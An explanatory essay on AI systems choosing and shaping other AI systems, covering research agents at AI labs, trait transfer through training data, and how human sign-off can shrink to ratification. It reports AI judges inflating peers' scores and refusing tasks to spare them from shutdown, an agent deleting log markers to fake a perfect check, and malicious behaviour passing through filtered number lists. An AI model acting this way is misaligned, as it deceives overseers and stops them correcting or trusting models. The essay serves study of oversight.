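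The eight models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5, GLM 4.7, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. All of them protected a peer in at least one way. According to Gizmodo, GLM 4.7 most consistently did so by misreporting. Kahn reports that Gemini 3 Pro wrote elaborate technical reasons for counting wrong answers as right, while Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused tasks that would end in a peer's shutdown and argued that the peer deserved an appeal. The paper's highest rate, up to 99%, does not measure inflated scores.

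Yang, in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, ran a similar test on four models. Some overrode the instructions, some refused on moral grounds, and some complied. A company would find an inflated score harder to notice than a refusal, because the score looks like an ordinary pass.

Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the research, told Kahn that her team did not know the cause of the behaviour. The possibilities include role-playing, patterns in the training data, safety training that taught the models too broad an idea of harm, and a real motive to preserve other models. The team had not then tested whether models would do the same for people.

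Other researchers later repeated the experiments with five of the models and confirmed the main results, including that models protect a peer more after cooperating well with it. Their rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within ten points of the originals, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than twenty. The original team also got different numbers when they reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same setup, so Google may have changed the model between runs.

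The same researchers then replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would be dismissed after a low score, keeping the history of cooperation the same. The four models they tested as judges were about as lenient towards the employee as towards the AI system, with no significant difference. The judges also understood that they were marking a person. A separate model that read their reports recognised the subject as a person in at least 99.8% of the runs.

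If the models protected their peers out of loyalty to other AI systems, they should have been more lenient towards AI systems than towards people. Similar leniency towards both fits better with a general reluctance to harm a colleague, or with models acting out a familiar story about the workplace. Loyalty is still possible, because the two kinds of leniency could have different causes and happen to be equally strong. The comparison also used only one way of telling the models about their past cooperation. With only 50 runs per condition and rates near a half, chance alone can produce a gap of almost 20 points, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

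Unlike own-family preference, general leniency helps whichever systems are already in service, including those of rival developers. Suppose a company runs 100 agents from lineage A. Twenty of them are bad enough to replace, and lineage B will supply the replacements. After an honest review, A keeps 80 places, so its fitness at this company is 0.8. If the judge spares half of the failing agents, A keeps 90 places, and B gets ten instead of twenty.

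The link with past cooperation could matter more in the long run, because if judges are more lenient with agents that have cooperated with them, agreeable systems will survive more reviews than disagreeable ones of the same quality.

Companies can remove most of an AI judge's reasons for leniency by withholding its history of cooperation with the system it is scoring and not telling it what a low score will lead to. A person can also re-mark a sample of the answers. This works well when the answers are facts or sums that can be checked, but less well when the judge is scoring helpfulness, because a generous score looks much like an honest difference of opinion.

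## Research agents: choosing data, experiments and successor models

In the insurer's case, the judge's marks helped shape the developer's next model. To produce that model, people or AI systems also had to decide what to try, which data to use and which version to keep. Research agents, which are AI agents that write code, run experiments and analyse results for a developer, now do much of this work.

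### Six choices that make a successor

Suppose the developer of the insurer's mid-priced model starts work on the next version. It picks a research direction, such as better handling of long insurance documents, and gathers training data. It picks a teacher (an existing model that writes or labels more examples) and sets the reward signals (the scores that training tries to raise). Training produces a series of checkpoints (saved versions of the weights), and one of them goes forward. Finally, the developer decides whether to release the result.

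Two documents from 2026 describe how OpenAI and Anthropic divide these choices between people and models. In *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, covers the same subject with internal figures. The table combines both documents with what the two companies have published about their training methods.

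| Choice | What people do | What AI systems do |
|---|---|---|
| Research direction | Set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue | Suggest next steps, but rarely plan at a high level |
| Training data | Direct the work | Help to build datasets, and screen examples |
| Teacher | Pick the model and write the principles it follows | Write and rank the examples |
| Reward signals | Write the tests and scoring guides | Mark answers against the guides |
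| Checkpoint | Judge results and decide whether to scale up or pause | Monitor training runs and launch some of them |
| Release | Decide | Help to test the candidate |

People have the most control over the first and last choices. OpenAI says people "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems". In the middle rows, people mostly choose a recipe and AI systems supply the content.

In January 2026, Anthropic released a new constitution for Claude, a long document on how it wants the model to behave. Anthropic explained that Claude uses the constitution to write training conversations, draft responses that fit the stated values, and rank possible responses. Future Claude models can learn from all of these. Anthropic is responsible for the constitution's wording, but Claude decides what each passage implies for a particular conversation.

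*Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) describes a similar arrangement. A reasoning model read safety rules written by people at OpenAI and wrote answers that applied them. A judge model, which also had the rules, discarded the poor answers. The researchers then trained the reasoning model on the remaining answers without showing it the rules. The judge also gave rewards during further training.

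### How much of the research AI systems do

Anthropic's figures have risen fastest for code. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. This is weak evidence of who made the choices, because an engineer who asks for a particular function has already made the important choice.

In September Anthropic published a more useful measure, the R&D Automation Index, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The research organisation Epoch AI developed the underlying scale. Its *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) had proposed that researchers track the automation of AI research itself, because the usual trend lines rely on things that are easy to measure. The levels run from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop, according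 to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

The top three levels matter most for successor models. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. A researcher might tell an agent which data filter to write and check each stage. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The researcher might ask for better training data on insurance documents and let the agent decide which filters to try. At AL5, the agent would notice the weakness on insurance documents itself, choose a fix, test it and deploy it.

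In August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the measured work was at AL5. Subtracting the share Claude led leaves roughly two-thirds at AL3. In terms of the six choices, a move from AL3 to AL4 hands AI many of the decisions about data and experiments, while people still choose the direction and decide on release until AL5.

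Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings from records such as Slack messages. The models could overrate their own family's contribution, as many AI judges overrate answers from their own family. People also often settle things in conversation, which the records can miss. If a researcher proposes an idea over lunch and an agent writes it up, the agent may get the credit. Anthropic could test for both problems by having staff and another developer's models rate a sample of the same records.

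OpenAI's research organisation logged 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour in August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). As recently as June, agents had put in less effort than people. OpenAI sorted the agents' work into six phases of research, from choosing directions to communicating findings. Use of agents grew between January and August, but they were still rarely used for high-level planning.

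A later update, which shares the title OpenAI's *Research acceleration* and adds the subtitle "The jagged frontier", has data up to October. OpenAI estimates how often agents finish a task on their own:

| Task | Earlier success rate | October success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Work that takes a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% |
| Work that takes a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% |

Agents' success rates also depended on the kind of work, at 79% for tasks that involved monitoring a training run and 35% for those that involved launching one. For the checkpoint decision, this suggests that the researcher who decides what happens to a run will often first see an agent's account of how it is going.

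The most independent evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. It spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and published its findings on 5 November. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI use, an estimate METR regards as very uncertain. On a simple reading, Anthropic would be progressing 1.2 times as fast as before without using AI.

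AI systems can speed up research without choosing its direction. Anthropic staff told METR that the gains in speed come mainly from AI assistance rather than fully autonomous contributions, although METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more. In a response that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own. One of them, in his summary, is that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

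Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. The unredacted evidence includes staff polls, which are hard to interpret. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees using the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they were unaided. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, and in May METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a small staff survey in its February risk report. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the public evidence on the subject as almost entirely dependent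 on patchy, voluntary releases from companies.

### Choices inside a goal that people set

A person can set the goal while an agent makes hundreds of smaller choices on the way to it. The clearest published case is an Anthropic project from April 2026 on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two measurements marked the range of possible results. The floor was how well the weak supervisor did alone, and the ceiling was how well the strong model did when trained on correct answers. The measure of success was

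gap recovered = (result − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

If the floor were 60 and the ceiling 80, a result of 70 would recover half the gap between them. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the actual gap in a week. Claude-based agents recovered 97% over 800 cumulative hours, at a computing cost of about $18,000, or $22.50 an hour.

The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The winning method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so a high score was not quite what the researchers wanted. But the rubric limited the influence of the agents' own preferences, because an agent could waste time on methods it found elegant without raising their scores.

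Ordinary research has fewer fixed scores to aim for, and a researcher has to judge what to try next. Anthropic tested this judgment on 129 moments in real sessions where one of its researchers had taken an unproductive detour. It showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. It preferred the suggestion of the best November 2025 model in 51% of comparisons, and that of Mythos Preview in April 2026 in 64%.

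Anthropic chose these moments because the researcher had gone wrong, which favours the model. On 127 other moments, where the researcher's move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. This suggests the judge doesn't simply prefer Claude's text to people's, though it could still have a milder preference. The comparison included no other developers' models, so it doesn't show whether the judge would favour Claude models over them. With 129 cases, the 64% figure has a sampling margin of about eight points either way.

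Independent tests of open-ended research are scarce and less favourable. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results. A repeat of one case with GPT-5.6 Sol ended similarly. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, and researchers may be especially critical of work on their own questions. Still, the outcome fits the laboratories' own view that agents are better at execution than at judgement.

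None of this evidence suggests that research agents steer the companies using them towards models from their own family. Such favouritism would have little effect at a company that builds only one family, because every successor belongs to it. The more realistic concern is that agents could influence which dispositions the successor gets.

### How a disposition enters without a plan

A developer can pass on a model's dispositions through three ordinary decisions, each with a sensible reason behind it.

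The developer's own best model is the natural choice of teacher. It is capable and cheap to run in-house, and it is legally safer than a rival's model, since large developers' terms of service forbid customers to train competing models on the outputs. The student learns the teacher's habits along with its skills. If the teacher hedges every medical answer, the student will probably learn to hedge too, even though the developer chose the teacher for its ability.

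The developer also needs a filter, because a teacher produces more examples than it can use and some are bad. Suppose 20% of the candidate examples flatter the user, which makes the odds of flattery 1 to 4, or 0.25. A filter model keeps 60% of the flattering examples and 50% of the others. The odds rise by a factor of 60 ÷ 50:

0.25 × 1.2 = 0.30

Flattering examples now make up 23% of the training data. If the same model then picks which answers to reward, with the same bias, the odds of an example being flattering rise to 0.36 and the share to 26%. A researcher who read a few dozen accepted examples would not notice the bias, because each one is a reasonable answer and a rise from 20% to 26% is too small to detect in so few.

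The grader has the strongest influence of the three because reinforcement learning searches for answers that raise the score, while a filter can only choose among existing examples. The model tries many answers, shifts towards the kind that scores best and then tries variations on it. If a grader adds half a point for flattery, the model will therefore flatter more and more until some other part of the score offsets the gain.

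If one model serves as teacher, filter and grader, its preferences add up, whereas models from different developers may partly cancel out each other's preferences unless they share them. Parikh's finding that labels from GPT-4o slightly shifted another model family's brand choices suggests that filling just one of these roles is enough for a small effect.

### A trait that passes through lists of numbers

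The obvious defence is to inspect the data and remove whatever shows the unwanted trait. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this works. Cloud and colleagues told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls. They then asked this model, the teacher, to continue sequences of numbers, and discarded every response that contained anything except a short, correctly formatted list of numbers.

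They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of these lists and asked it for its favourite animal in dozens of wordings. It answered "owl" about 12% of the time before training and more than 60% afterwards. Students trained on numbers from a teacher without the owl instruction showed no such change. The effect also appeared with other animals and with trees, and when the teacher wrote computer code instead of numbers.

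The same method also passed on malicious behavior. Earlier research had found that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code without telling the user can become broadly malicious. Cloud and colleagues used such a model as the teacher and removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from its output. Students trained on the remaining numbers gave harmful answers to neutral questions almost 10% of the time, for example by recommending violence. The student model never did this before training, and students of harmless teachers did it less than 1% of the time.

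Cloud and colleagues could not reliably tell number lists written by a model that loved owls from other lists, either by manual inspection or with AI classifiers. The trait passed to another model only through training. Putting the lists into a model's prompt had no effect, so the numbers do not seem to contain a message that a model can read.

Whether a teacher model's preference passes to a student depends on the base model, the trained model that each starts from. Numbers generated by a GPT-4.1 nano teacher did not reliably change students built on other models, such as Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The exception was GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which passed preferences to each other and had started training from the same initial weights.

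A short calculation shows why a shared start matters. Let teacher and student begin with the same weights, and let the teacher's training shift them by a small amount Δₜ. For a given input, the teacher's output then changes by about J Δₜ, where J is a table of how much each output changes when each weight does. A student that takes one small training step towards copying the teacher's output moves its own weights by

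Δₛ = η Jᵀ J Δₜ

where η is the size of the step. To see whether the two shifts point the same way, multiply them together:

Δₜ · Δₛ = η ‖J Δₜ‖²

Because a square cannot be negative, the student's step never points away from the teacher's, whatever the input. If a training objective such as "prefer owls" produced the teacher's shift, the student also moves towards that objective or, at worst, makes no progress on it. Cloud and colleagues prove a general version of this. The guarantee no longer holds if the student starts from different weights, because its J then describes a different network.

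The proof covers a single tiny training step in which the student copies the teacher's full output. Real students take many steps and see only the words or numbers the teacher produced, so the proof helps explain the result but doesn't predict its size.

A follow-up, *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2025), traced most of the effect to a small number of tokens, at the places in a list where teachers with different preferences would have written different numbers. Leaving those tokens out of the training removed most of the transfer. Even paraphrasing the prompts was usually enough to suppress the effect. A developer would therefore have simple ways to block this channel, but would first have to suspect a problem.

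Changing the teacher's lineage would also help, but only up to a point. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (2026), Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues started with an ordinary collection of paired answers, with one answer in each pair marked as better. They scored each pair by how much more a model favoured the better answer when instructed to have some trait than without that instruction, then kept the highest-scoring pairs without changing their text. Models trained on this selection acquired the trait, even when their architecture differed from the scoring model's. The selection was deliberate, and a filter that is merely biased would presumably have a weaker effect. But the result suggests that a filter can pass a disposition to a model of another lineage.

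The consequences for successor models depend on how the developer builds them. Companies often release several models from one expensive initial training run. When teacher and student come from the same run, as in OpenAI's deliberative alignment, traits can pass between them even through examples that look irrelevant. A model trained from scratch starts from different weights, which probably prevents this, but it can still acquire traits in ordinary ways, such as by imitating the teacher's style or learning a grader's preferences. In either case, the teacher must already have the trait. These experiments show how a disposition can survive inspection, not that current models have dangerous ones to pass on.

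### When a fixed score picks the next version

An AI system's judgment enters the selection in all these examples, but not in the Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which Boudry counts as domesticated. The system starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model and the program that surrounds it. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents. A model studies the parent's failures and suggests an improvement, the parent rewrites its own program accordingly, and the new version attempts a set of coding tasks. The new version joins the archive if it still works as a coding agent.

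A formula determines which agents become parents. For an agent that solves a fraction a of the tasks and already has n working offspring, the weight is

weight = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 ÷ (1 + n)

An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the total for the archive. The weight is the product of two factors, one that favours high scores and one that favours agents with few offspring. An agent that solves 50% of the tasks and has no offspring has a weight of 0.50, which drops to 0.125 once it has three offspring. An agent that solves only 30% and has no offspring has almost the same weight, 0.119, so the system keeps exploring less successful branches.

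After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14% to 31% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The language model inside the agents stayed the same, and only the program around it changed, for example through better tools for editing files. The process therefore produced successors to the program but not to the model, which was only run more times.

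The language model decided which changes to try, so its habits affected which versions were available to select, but it did not choose which version became a parent. If it preferred its own style of code, that style could spread only alongside better scores, and would die out where it lowered them. If a grader with the same preference replaced the coding tests, that style could raise the score directly.

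Anthropic uses a similar arrangement each time it releases a model. It gives Claude a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run faster while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude can propose any change, and its score is the measured speed-up. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026.

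Fixed scores can also fail, because an agent can satisfy the measurement without doing the work. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to reduce a fault in which agents claimed to have used tools that they had never run. Their check relied on markers in the agent's logs. One version removed the markers and got a perfect score, although it had been told to leave them alone. Zhang and colleagues found this by reading the archive, which records every agent's parent and every change to its code. A biased grader makes no such edit, so its bias can be detected only from a large number of plausible marks.

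## When human approval decides and when it only ratifies

Every selector described so far worked under rules that a person had approved. In the insurer's case, people signed off at four steps but reviewed none of the individual choices. How much control a signature gives depends on what the person knows when signing. Economists worked out much of the reasoning for human organisations long before AI systems made these choices.

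### Whoever has the information

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) defines formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over a company's board but limited control over what it does.

Their model has a boss and a subordinate who choose among projects that look alike until somebody investigates them. The boss learns what each project is worth with probability p, and the subordinate does so with probability s. An informed boss picks the project she prefers. An uninformed boss approves whatever the subordinate proposes, because a project she picked blindly would probably be worse. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability

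(1 − p) × s

Suppose an AI agent at the insurer proposes a model for every new project, so s = 1. If the IT manager looks into 80% of the proposals herself, the agent settles the other 20%, though her signature looks the same on all of them.

Approving without checking can be sensible. Aghion and Tirole use a number between 0 and 1, α, for the share of her best possible profit that a manager can expect from her subordinate's favourite project. With α at 0.9, she loses 10% on average by not checking. But if the subordinate is an AI agent that quietly favours its own developer's models, the true α is lower than she thinks, and she will check too little.

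Overload makes this worse. When the boss has m subordinates, she investigates each proposal up to the point where

(1 − αs) × B = g′(m × p)

The left side is what she gains by being informed, where B is the profit from her preferred project. The right side is the cost of a little more attention, which rises with the total she already gives. More subordinates raise the right side, so p has to fall. In the extreme case her total attention is fixed, so a manager who can investigate eight proposals a week covers 80% of them if she gets ten, 20% if she gets forty and 2% if she gets four hundred. Urgency has a similar effect, because a manager who waits for more information loses part of the project's profit.

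Aghion and Tirole see an advantage in overloading a boss, because human subordinates take more initiative when the boss interferes less. AI agents probably don't need this encouragement, so a company that overloads the people overseeing them gives up control and gets less in return.

An uninformed boss keeps some power if her subordinate can offer proof that she can check without effort. She can then refuse any proposal that lacks proof it won't leave her worse off. When an AI agent recommends a model, the model's price or its result on the company's own tests would serve as proof, but the agent's opinion that the model writes more clearly would not.

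### Three names from forty

Suppose the insurer is choosing a model for its claims department from 40 candidates. An AI agent reads all 40 descriptions and shortlists three. The head of claims chooses freely among those three and would probably say that the decision was hers.

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, offer a way to divide the credit. They measure how uncertain the outcome still is after the automation has done its part:

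human share = H(outcome, given the automation's output) ÷ H(outcome)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Each bit halves the number of equally likely options, so choosing one of N takes log₂ N bits.

- Choosing one from 40 takes log₂ 40 = 5.3 bits
- Choosing one from 3 takes log₂ 3 = 1.6 bits
- Cutting 40 to 3 accounts for the difference, 3.7 bits

The agent has supplied 70% of the choice and the head of claims 30%.

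This assumes that all 40 candidates start equal and that she is equally likely to pick any of the three. If she picks the first name on the list 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, she adds only 0.9 bits, or 17%. If 37 of the candidates were obviously unsuitable, anybody would have removed them, and she made the whole of the real choice, which was among the remaining three.

Douer and Meyer intend the measure for automated systems in general. They demonstrate it on weapon systems that classify objects as targets and leave the final decision to an operator. They found the human share is often low even when the operator can override everything. Their model assumes the system's behaviour is stable over time, which isn't true of an AI service that its supplier keeps updating.

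The measure captures a person's influence on the choice but not the quality of their judgment. A head of claims who picked from the shortlist by rolling a die would contribute her full 1.6 bits, while one who checked everything and rightly agreed with the agent each time would contribute zero.

### Swapping the selector

The delegated share is the fraction of selection decisions that AI selectors in fact settle. Measuring it requires a test that does not treat the candidates as equal. The test is to replace the AI selector with another, keep the candidates and reviewers the same, and count how many final outcomes change.

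In the shortlist example, the answer depends on how much the two selectors' lists overlap. The table assumes that the head of claims has a fixed order of preference and that each candidate on the two lists is equally likely to be her favourite.

| Names that the two shortlists share | Outcomes that change |
|---|---|
| All three | 0% |
| Two | 50% |
| One | 80% |
| None | 100% |

Replacing one name on a three-name list changes half the outcomes. The old and new lists share two names and contain four candidates between them, and the outcome stays the same only if the person's favourite of the four is on both lists. When the lists have no name in common, switching lists changes every outcome. In this sense the agent decides them all, although a person chose freely each time.

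The result also depends on the replacement. If two AI selectors share similar preferences, swapping one for the other changes little, and the test will understate their combined influence. A company should also try a different kind of selector, such as an experienced engineer or a simple rule.

Some outcomes will change by chance, because models and people are both inconsistent. Suppose a company repeats 100 decisions with a new selector and 40 come out differently. It then repeats them with the original selector, and 10 come out differently. The new selector therefore accounts for roughly 30 of the 40 changes. Both repeats would need reviewers who hadn't seen the cases before, since remembering them would spoil the comparison.

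The test is simpler for a router because nobody reviews its individual picks. Every request that the replacement router would send to a different model counts as a changed outcome. There seems to be no published test of this kind for any of the selectors, so nobody can yet quantify the delegated share.

### Why few overrulings prove little

Companies usually have a figure that is easier to collect, the number of times people overruled the AI system. Suppose the system makes 100 proposals, 90 right and 10 wrong.

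| Reviewer | Wrong proposals rejected | Right proposals rejected | Total overruled | Wrong proposals approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything unread | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Reads carefully | 8 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Rejects every tenth proposal unread | 1 | 9 | 10 | 9 |

A reviewer's override rate doesn't show how well they review. A careful reviewer can have the same rate as one who automatically rejects every tenth proposal. If an agent's next 100 proposals were all correct, a perfect reviewer would overrule none of them, and neither would one who approved everything without reading it. The ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference matters more. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as this ability. Measuring it requires cases where someone knows the advice is wrong.

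A low rate of overruling can even be a sign of strong control. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting overrulings as a measure of real authority, but warn that subordinates don't propose projects they know the boss will reject. Similarly, an agent that has learned from earlier rejections that the manager refuses unencrypted services would stop suggesting them. Her overrulings would fall to zero because her preferences now shape the proposals.

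### Reviewers who get wrong advice

Several experiments have measured how people respond to wrong advice. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises one in which 27 radiologists rated 40 mammograms with AI suggestions, 12 of which the experimenters had deliberately made wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

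Experience helped, but even the experts got more than half of these cases wrong, on a task they did every day. In another experiment in the same summary, people wrote all the advice, but the experimenters labelled some of it as coming from an AI system. Wrong advice lowered accuracy under either label, which suggests that the cause is not particular to AI. Other studies disagree about whether people trust machines more or less than human advisers.

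*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (July 2026) reports more encouraging results. People checked whether cases met the requirements for a default judgment, a ruling against a party that has not responded to a claim. The AI assistant outperformed unassisted people on every requirement. People who worked with it accepted some of its errors but caught most of them, and its correct advice helped them more than its mistakes hurt them.

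The tasks may explain much of the difference. A legal reviewer can compare each recommendation with a stated requirement, whereas a radiologist has to interpret a faint shadow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated output, varies with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

None of these experiments tested managers who approve an AI system's choice of model, a job that includes both kinds of task. Checking that a vendor meets a security standard is like the legal review. Deciding which of three models will best handle unusual claims is closer to reading a mammogram, and the shortlist's order and wording probably influence that decision more.

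### Twice the code and a thinner review

The longest record of people supervising AI output at work comes from software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before the company merges it into the product.

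The company's average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored. With stricter controls, He and colleagues attribute a rise of about 1.5 times to AI use. The merge rate and the share of changes that developers later reverted both stayed roughly flat.

Meanwhile, the share of pull requests with an automated AI review rose from 19% to 84%, and the share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. Total volume grew to 3.1 times its starting level, so the table also shows what happened to every 1,000 pull requests at the start and to the corresponding 3,100 at the end.

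| Human involvement | Share before | Share after | Number before | Number after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review with a written comment | 39% | 21% | 390 | 650 |
| Approval without a comment | 50% | 47% | 500 | 1,460 |
| No human review | 11% | 32% | 110 | 990 |

The number of changes on which a colleague commented rose by about two-thirds, but the number that no colleague reviewed rose ninefold. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while approvals without comment per reviewer doubled. This resembles Aghion and Tirole's overloaded boss, whose attention stays the same while the number of decisions grows.

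Several findings suggest that human review did not become a formality. The share of reverts fell slightly, when it should have risen if reviewers had let more faulty code through. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues found that, after adjusting for size, AI-authored changes drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first human review to merging than other changes by the same author in the same month.

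However, a stable merge rate means little if review has become more lenient, as He and colleagues point out. Late in the study, the company also began to let AI reviewers approve some changes automatically. The time within which 90% of changes were finished fell in early 2026, which He and colleagues attribute to more changes skipping commented human review. For changes that did get such a review, the figure was still about 73 hours, compared with about 63 before the volume of changes rose. Counting reverts misses faults that take months to appear and code that works but is hard to maintain. The merge rate also fell somewhat, from 91% to 85%, perhaps because reviewers became stricter or developers abandoned more of their own attempts.

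Reverts would also have stayed flat if the AI-written code was good enough to need little review. In that case review did become a formality, but this caused no visible harm. Planting faults in the code, like the wrong suggestions in the mammogram experiment, could distinguish between these explanations, but He and colleagues had only the company's records.

By the end, people visibly engaged with about a fifth of the changes. Authors, AI tools and AI reviewers decided another third among themselves. Nearly half received silent approval, which could mean careful agreement or a quick click. Some of these silently approved changes may well have contained a line that commits the product to one company's AI model.

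Human review also appears to be declining in public code, though the evidence is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers repositories from 224 organisations, mostly AI developers. Human comments per thousand lines fell for both AI-assisted and other changes. The human review rate was typically 8.1 points lower for AI-assisted changes, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so it may depend more on who submits the changes than on whether they used AI.

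*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 61% of pull requests written by agents in popular projects had no recorded review, though it notes that maintainers may read code without leaving a trace. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests made by a person working with AI received no review or comment from anyone else.

By contrast, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four out of five agents got more comments than those written by people, though they merged faster. More comments don't necessarily mean more human attention, since agents wrote 72% of the review comments in the study of popular projects.

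### Where people keep real control

If people have a fixed amount of attention, they keep more control by making a few choices that limit many others, and by using their own information to make them. Reviewing more choices one by one will not restore control under that constraint.

Human approval can decide most of the outcome when a person sets the list of approved models. Suppose an IT manager cuts 40 candidates to five herself, and a router then picks among the five for each request. Her cut supplies 3 bits of the selection and the router's pick supplies 2.3, and her one decision governs every request the router handles. If all the models on her list come from a single lineage, no router or orchestrator can shift runs to another lineage. But if she asked a chatbot to draft the list and then approved it, she is only ratifying the chatbot's choice.

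Budgets limit how many runs an AI selector can create, but a single budget for all models doesn't change each lineage's share of the runs, as in the example of the two delegating models.

Being able to reverse a choice also gives control, but only over choices bad enough to be worth reversing. Aghion and Tirole describe arrangements in which the subordinate acts without asking and the boss can step in later at some cost. She does so only when the damage exceeds that cost. If an insurer would have to spend $50,000 rewriting code to leave a vendor, it will tolerate any smaller loss from a poor choice. The threat to reverse is credible when the software can change models with one setting.

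People cannot overrule a choice they cannot see. In *Automatic Model Routing and Why I Want a Say* (2026), the software writer Markus Eisele wants software to handle routine model selection, but he also asks to see the decision and influence it when an investigation gets stuck. Thoughtworks objects that Fugu moves routing into a layer that the application team "neither controls nor observes". That team knows which actions are destructive and which subtasks a weaker model can handle, so the people with the relevant information don't make the choice.

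The decision to start a large training run probably gives people the most control over which lineages multiply. Such runs are few and expensive, so managers can spend weeks on each, and a refusal stops a successor from being created. Measuring that control in bits badly understates it. If managers approve 95% of proposed runs, each decision carries only about 0.3 bits on average, yet the power to refuse may shape every proposal.

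This control is real only if the managers know what they are approving. At laboratories where AI agents already lead part of the research, agents may also write the summary the managers rely on. The managers could ask a separate team to test the candidate, or read a random sample of the training data themselves. Without a check like these, they are uninformed bosses in Aghion and Tirole's sense, deciding whether to go ahead while the agents decide what the model will be like.

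### What Article 14 asks

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, a category that includes uses such as hiring. A router that picks models for ordinary office work would not normally be covered, although the system it serves might be.

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement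 and border control.

These duties have not started. The copy of *Article 14* on a website that tracks the Act lists start dates of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I.

Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act divides responsibility for automation bias unevenly between the companies that provide a system and those that use it. The provider has to make awareness of the bias possible, but the reviewers' employer usually decides how many cases each one handles and how quickly. Article 14 sets no limit on either. A reviewer with a stop button, a warning about automation bias and four hundred cases a week could have all the powers the article lists and still approve nearly everything unread.

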